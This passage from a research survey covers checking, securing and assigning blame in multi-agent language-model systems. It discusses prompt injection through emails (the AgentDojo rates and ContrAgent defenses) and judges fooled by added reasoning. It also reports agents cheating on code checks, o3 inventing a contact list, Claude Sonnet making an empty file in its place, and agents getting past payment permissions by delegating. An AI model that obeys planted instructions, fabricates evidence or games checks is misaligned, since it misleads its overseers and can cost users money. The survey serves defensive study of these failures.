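Most of these guarantees apply to a single agent. Dantas and colleagues list verifying several agents together as an open problem, because checking agents separately can miss collusion, cascading failures and misplaced trust. Only one of the seven systems they compare on this point covers several agents, and it does so only partly.

The main difficulty is the number of possible combinations of states. If each agent can be in 100 states, ten agents have $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, combinations. Dantas and colleagues also point out that if agents remember everything but can't see each other's internal state, no algorithm can always determine what a group of them could bring about by working together. The two studies of multi-agent verification in their survey avoided these problems by treating the whole system as a single machine.

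Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) checks cars in pairs, which works because a collision always involves two cars that were too close. Three or more language-model agents can together cause harm that no two of them would cause. Suppose three agents may each spend $40 from an account containing $100. Any two of them can spend at most $80, but all three can overdraw the account. Ye and Tan's rule that delegated budgets must together fit within the original budget prevents this harm, but each new kind of shared resource needs a similar rule.

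Bhardwaj and colleagues give four conditions under which separate contracts combine for agents that pass work along a chain. The agents' data formats must match, and so must their assumptions. No agent may do something that the next agent's contract prohibits. If an agent breaks a soft limit and recovers, its work must still meet the next agent's requirements. For instance, an agent that corrects a wrong price must correct it in the order it passes on, not just in its message to the customer.

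Their framework covers work that flows in one direction. Agents that negotiate or review each other's work send messages back and forth, so each one's assumptions depend on the other's guarantees. As with two cars, each guarantee would have to depend only on what the other agent has already done. ContrAgent leaves contracts that combine across agents to future work, and the survey recommends research on them. The survey contains no result comparable to the RSS result that no collisions occur if everyone complies.

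### What other agents might write

A driver can assume a limit on how hard the car ahead will brake, but a language-model agent can receive any text from another agent. That text may contain an honest mistake, an attempt to persuade the recipient to break a rule, or instructions that an outsider planted in an email or web page for an agent to obey. All three happen often enough to count as reasonably foreseeable under the IEEE standard's definition, so an agent should allow for them.

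Language-model agents often make mistakes. In He and colleagues' tests without guardrails, the four models broke at least one rule in 10% to 14% of retail tasks, 18% to 42% of airline tasks and 44% to 58% of Toolathlon tasks. An agent that pays an invoice just because another agent reports having checked it is therefore relying on something that often turns out to be false. English courts require people to guard against others' negligence when experience shows it to be common. Under that principle, the paying agent would have to check the invoice itself, at least when checking takes little effort.

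Persuasion is harder to measure because what counts as persuasion depends on the task. Vaid's experiments on cheating suggest that it can take very little text, since far more agents cheated after reading one sentence about which code the system accepted.

In the recorded AgentDojo runs, planted instructions had an average success rate of 18.0% across 22 models. GPT-4o followed them in 47.7% of cases under the benchmark's main attack. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may be more resistant. These rates apply only when an attack is present. A developer can't estimate how often attacks will occur the way one estimates how often drivers brake hard, because attackers choose whichever messages work and send more of them if they succeed.

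It therefore makes more sense to limit what a message can cause than what it can contain. ContrAgent's contracts for AgentDojo do this by tracking where information came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize an email, and the email contains an instruction to send money to a certain account. The account number appears in the email but not in the user's request, so ContrAgent treats it as untrusted and blocks the payment, even if the agent was fooled.

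This rule reduced the success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% across all models and from 47.7% to 11.1% for GPT-4o, which still completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before (71.8% compared with 72.6%). But the rule was easier to apply in the test than it would be in practice. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the account number has to come from the invoice, and the agent needs some way to tell that the payment is legitimate. In the test, ContrAgent took the list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's own description of each task's correct result. A real system would have to keep such a list or ask the user, which would make it slower and less convenient.

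About 18% of the attacks that got past ContrAgent led to tool calls with legitimate values, such as a known recipient. The other 82% involved no harmful tool call. Some distracted the agent from its work, while others got it to include something in its reply. If another agent reads that reply, its own contract has to treat the reply as untrusted too, even though it comes from a fellow agent.

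## Can anyone tell afterwards which agent was at fault?

A fault rule is useful only if someone can find out afterwards which agent broke it. When a formal contract covers the mistake, software can replay the log and find the breach. Otherwise, someone has to read the log and work out what happened.

Failure attribution is the task of working out which agent caused a failure. An investigator has a log of the steps a group of agents took on a task they failed to complete, and must name the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. Each step is one agent's action, such as a message or a tool call. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) note in *ASCon* that this can take a person tens of minutes per log, so most researchers study whether software can do it instead.

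### What counts as the decisive mistake

Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying the agent at fault, appeared in 2025. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses Who&When's definition of the decisive mistake, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed if everything before it stayed the same and the later steps adjusted to the correction.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the step at which failure became inevitable:

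$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{every possible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\}$$

A mistake doesn't make failure inevitable if a later agent has the job of catching it. If that agent misses the mistake, the fault moves to that agent.

In an invented example, a company asks four agents to order 50 chairs for an event on Friday.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Divides up the work |
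| 2 | Researcher | Misreads a supplier's website and reports delivery on Thursday, when the chairs will come the following Tuesday |
| 3 | Checker | Has the job of comparing the report with the website, but approves it without looking |
| 4 | Buyer | Places an order that nobody can cancel |

Under the Who&When definition, the researcher is at fault at step 2. Correcting step 3 would also have saved the task, but step 2 came earlier. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the checker is at fault at step 3, because until then the checker could have sent the report back. Taken literally, their formula puts the fault at step 4, because the buyer might also have happened to look at the website. They avoid this by counting only agents that are explicitly responsible for checking.

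A developer who wants to improve the system may care more about the checker, because researchers will always make some mistakes. But if different companies own the two agents, the definition of fault determines who pays for the chairs. Chen and colleagues' definition resembles the old doctrine of last clear chance, which put the whole loss on whoever had the final opportunity to avoid it. If each agent had its own contract, both would be at fault.

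*CoLFA* (2026) describes the rule that a third benchmark, LongRCA, uses for handoffs. The agent that gave an instruction is responsible if the instruction already contains the decisive error. The recipient is responsible if it departs from the instruction or adds a new decisive error. An agent that only passes an error along is not the root cause.

Under the Who&When definition, sometimes nobody is at fault. Suppose the buyer also orders 5 chairs instead of 50, and would have done so whatever the researcher reported. Correcting either mistake alone wouldn't save the task, so neither is decisive, just as no single vote made a difference in the 11–0 election. Chen and colleagues' definition always gives an answer, because a failed task must have become impossible to save at some step.

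Experts disagree even when they read the same log. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labeled every step of 289 logs. They disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another might accept their starting with code. The paper therefore keeps all the answers and ranks the steps by how many experts chose them.

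Chen and colleagues' experts agreed more often. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, an automatic method's accuracy is often measured against the judgments of people who did not fully agree with each other.

### How well automatic methods do

In the 2025 results on the 184 failures in Who&When, language models named the right agent about half the time and the right step about one time in eight. The logs recorded each agent's output but not the instructions and messages it had received. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of these cases, even a developer couldn't reliably identify the fault from such a log.

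Their own benchmark, from April 2026, contains 220 failed runs with complete logs and a working copy of each system. They also tested a method that picks out a step that may have caused the failure, then reruns the system from that point to check.

Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyMAS*, start from the error instead of the agent. For each type of error on a list, a language model decides whether the whole log supports, contradicts or leaves open the claim that some agent made that error. The model names the agents responsible only after this step. Qiao and colleagues report that the method improved results for every family of models they tried, including GPT and Gemini. It can name several agents for one error, so it could blame both the researcher and the checker for the late chairs.

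ASCon is a trained model that evaluates each step together with the steps before and after it and everything else the same agent did. Jiang and colleagues tested it on runs from a collection introduced in *AgenTracer*. Some of the failures in that collection came from faults that its makers inserted.

BLADE, from October 2026, audits how each agent used what it was given. In one of its examples, a program correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. Another agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer. A method that only traces where information came from would lead back to the program, even though the program's output was correct.

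BLADE first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. For up to two of those sources, it then assesses whether the agent used the source faithfully, misinterpreted it, accepted it without checking, passed on an existing error or repaired one. Finally, it chooses the decisive step from the whole log, and this choice can contradict the earlier assessments. Guo and colleagues took the idea from the rules for deciding which functions to blame when a program breaks its contracts.

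The next table shows how often each method was right. Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on natural failures from Who&When and on planted errors from *Who&When Pro*, its larger successor.

| Method and test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Language models on Who&When (2025) | 51–54% | 13–14% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete logs and re-running | 66.7% | 33.3% |
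| Jiang and colleagues (ASCon) | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| Guo and colleagues (BLADE), natural failures, hand-designed team | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues (BLADE), natural failures, automatically assembled teams | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Guo and colleagues (BLADE), planted errors, three systems | 59–84% | 57–81% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the tests differ. Chen and colleagues also gave the software the correct answer to the task, which an investigator may not have. Without it, the figures for complete logs fell to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step.

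In one of Chen and colleagues' three systems, the software identified the right step in 52% of failures that began late in the run but only 8% of those that began early. An early mistake, such as a bad plan, may not show until other agents have acted on it. A company whose agents usually act last could therefore get more than its share of the blame.

### Why planted errors flatter the results

To build Who&When Pro, researchers replay a successful run up to some point, insert an error and let the run continue. They keep the run only if the error turns success into failure (*ReCast*, 2026). This gives 12,326 failed runs whose cause is known without experts having to agree on it.

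But planted errors can be detectable from their wording alone. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that labeled each step using only the words in that step's reasoning. It couldn't detect that an agent had contradicted an earlier result, yet it found 95% to 100% of the planted errors in the two systems they tested. GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, found 58.8% in one of those systems.

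On another benchmark that mixes planted and natural errors, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Which of the two scores higher overall therefore depends on the proportion of planted errors in the test.

Before testing BLADE, Guo and colleagues removed some obvious clues, such as a progress record that revealed the planted step in 636 of 811 runs from one system. Other clues may remain, and BLADE's audit was much less informative about natural failures. When it flagged an agent's decision as a misuse of information, that decision was the decisive step 59.5% of the time in that system's planted failures and 11.9% of the time in its natural ones.

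ASCon's figures may also be too high for ordinary failures, since it learned from a collection that includes inserted faults.

Models trained on planted errors may also be easy to fool. Xu and Gao trained judges that were at least 99.7% accurate, then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, where the original logs had none. The judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while models without this training lost at most 9 points. If a judge like this decided who had to pay, a company could protect its agents by having them write out more reasoning.

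### From accuracy to liability

On natural failures, BLADE would identify the wrong agent in 33 to 41 cases out of 100. A developer looking for a bug can tolerate some false leads, but making the wrong company pay is much worse.

Identifying the right step matters too, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to show what the defendant did wrong. BLADE selects a step and always attributes the failure to the agent that took it. On the hand-designed team, it identified the right agent in 58.6% of cases and the right step in 31.0%, so in more than a quarter of cases it picked the right agent but the wrong mistake. An investigator can use these methods to decide where to look first, but they are far too inaccurate to settle a dispute by themselves.

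Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a log can never distinguish a cause of failure from something that happened alongside it. They want investigators to restore the system to a moment during the run, change only the suspected mistake in what the agent sees, and let the same agent continue.

Telling afterwards which agent was at fault is harder than it sounds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system in which tools fail at random, and continued from each one with a fixed program instead of a language model. Copies restored from the same state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state didn't record how far the original run had got through its sequence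 of random numbers. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

An exact replay may be impossible if the language model runs on its provider's computers. The investigator would then have to run both versions many times and compare how often they fail. If the chair order failed in nine runs out of ten with the researcher's mistake and one in ten without it, that would be good evidence the mistake mattered. The comparison still wouldn't show whether the checker should have caught the mistake.

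### When the agents belong to different organizations

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, separates the question of which agent caused the outcome from the question of which person or organization authorized that agent's action. A company that runs all the agents can answer both by logging every step and linking each agent to a named owner. When several companies run the agents, each has only its own part of the log.

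Suppose an outside company runs the researcher in the chair example. The buyer's company sees a message that promises delivery on Thursday, but it can't tell whether the researcher misread the website or the website was wrong that day.

When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system in their tests, the share of cases in which the agent at fault was correctly identified fell from 66% to 54%, and the share in which the step at fault was correctly identified fell from 30% to 17%. A company may find it even harder to identify which of another company's agents was at fault, because it may not see all their outputs either.

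Reid and colleagues recommend a shared system of identities, a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and a signature from each company on its own part of the record. A signature commits a company to its account of events but doesn't prove that the account is true. A signed record is therefore weaker evidence than the cryptographic proof of guilt in some voting protocols, which relies on an agent signing two contradictory messages. The companies would also need to agree on what happens when a record is missing, because otherwise a company that expects its agents to be at fault has a good reason to keep poor logs.

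On the open internet there may be no such agreement. A company may not know whom the other agent represents, or even whether it is an AI agent.

### Outcomes with no single faulty step

Some harms arise from many actions that were each reasonable, which Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation. They imagine a market in which thousands of AI agents shop for the cheapest insurance or energy. One seller cuts its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price to cope with the demand, so they all leave for the next seller, and the cycle repeats. Correcting any one agent's choice would change almost nothing, so nobody is at fault under the Who&When definition. Reid and colleagues say that only the group as a whole caused such an outcome. The formal definitions of group blame could in principle divide the blame among the agents, but applying them requires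 knowing what the group could have done instead and what it would have had to give up.

A real case from 2025 falls in between. Four agents were organizing an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of pointing out that the list didn't exist. The other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them that it didn't exist.

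Correcting o3's invention would have prevented all this, so o3 is at fault under the Who&When definition. It is much harder to say when failure became inevitable, because every agent had many later chances to stop searching.

Reid and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which people will answer for a system, such as its owner or whoever approved it, so that accountability doesn't depend entirely on finding one decisive agent afterwards.

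### Long chains of delegation

Agents often pass parts of a task to other agents, which may pass them on again. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that this scatters the decision, the evidence and the responsibility. Solozobov compared four kinds of system on six kinds of record needed to reconstruct a decision. Programs that follow fixed rules supply five of the six automatically, while systems of AI agents fully supply none. These results come from one author's analysis and have not been measured in working systems. Solozobov also predicts that longer chains of agents create more trouble, but this is untested.

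It is easy to see why they might. If each handoff has a 95% chance of leaving a usable record, a chain of ten handoffs leaves a complete record only

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

of the time.

Delegation can also hide a lack of permission. An agent that isn't allowed to make payments can ask one that is, and the second agent may treat the request as a legitimate order. Its log then shows a payment by an agent with valid permission. Reid and colleagues recommend checking at every sensitive step that the person behind the request has authorized it.

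In one example, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then notices a mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent has checked its limit only once, several days before, and agrees to a deal above the new limit. Neither the seller nor its agent did anything wrong. People made both mistakes, one in setting the original limit and the other in designing a permission system that didn't check the limit again before the purchase.

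### The people behind the agents

An AI agent can't pay damages, so any liability has to fall on a person or company. The candidates include the developer of the language model, the company that built the agent, the company that deployed it and the user.

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) proposes a rule for dividing responsibility among the model, the agent, the agent's owner and the user. Whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it, because they could have refused. The model is responsible for how it responds to a request, and the agent for acting on that response. The owner is ultimately responsible for the agent, and the user is responsible for choosing to rely on the whole chain.

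An advantage of this rule is that nobody has to trace a mistake back to its origin. In the chair example, the company that ordered the chairs would answer for relying on the report. But the rule holds people at the start of the chain less responsible than negligence law does. Negligence law also blames Owen, who handed his car keys to a drunk driver. Burgess does accept that blame could shift toward anyone who ran their agents under negligent policies.

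Suppose a thief hides instructions in an email to a supplier. The supplier's agent follows them and sends a customer's agent a new bank account number, and the customer's agent pays the thief $10,000. Under negligence law, a company's fault would depend on whether a reasonable person in its position would have foreseen the conduct of the other company's agent and taken precautions.

The customer's company could have foreseen this, since language-model agents are known to follow planted instructions. But under the law, it was negligent only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Phoning the supplier to confirm a new account number takes a few minutes, which is reasonable for a payment of $10,000 but probably not for one of $10. The supplier may have been careless too, if it let an agent that reads email from strangers also send out payment details.

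Under the American Restatement, the thief's crime would do little to excuse the companies, because this kind of attack is becoming quite predictable. On Goldberg and Zipursky's view, the crime might still count in the companies' favor.

The model's developer is less directly involved in the harm. It knows that its model sometimes follows planted instructions, but not which customers will connect the model to a bank account. A developer that tested for the problem and warned its customers would have a much stronger case that it was not at fault than one that advertised the model as safe for payments.

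In cases like this, a court may not need to identify the decisive step, because people were careless before the run started, for example by giving an agent permission to pay without requiring a check on new accounts. Evidence of this is in settings, test results and staff emails, which are often easier to interpret than a long log of agents' messages. The court would still have to decide whether the missing precaution made a difference, and here a phone call would have stopped the payment.

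Courts can also divide the loss, as in the German case of the running pedestrian. If two companies owned the researcher and the checker, each could pay for some of the chairs.
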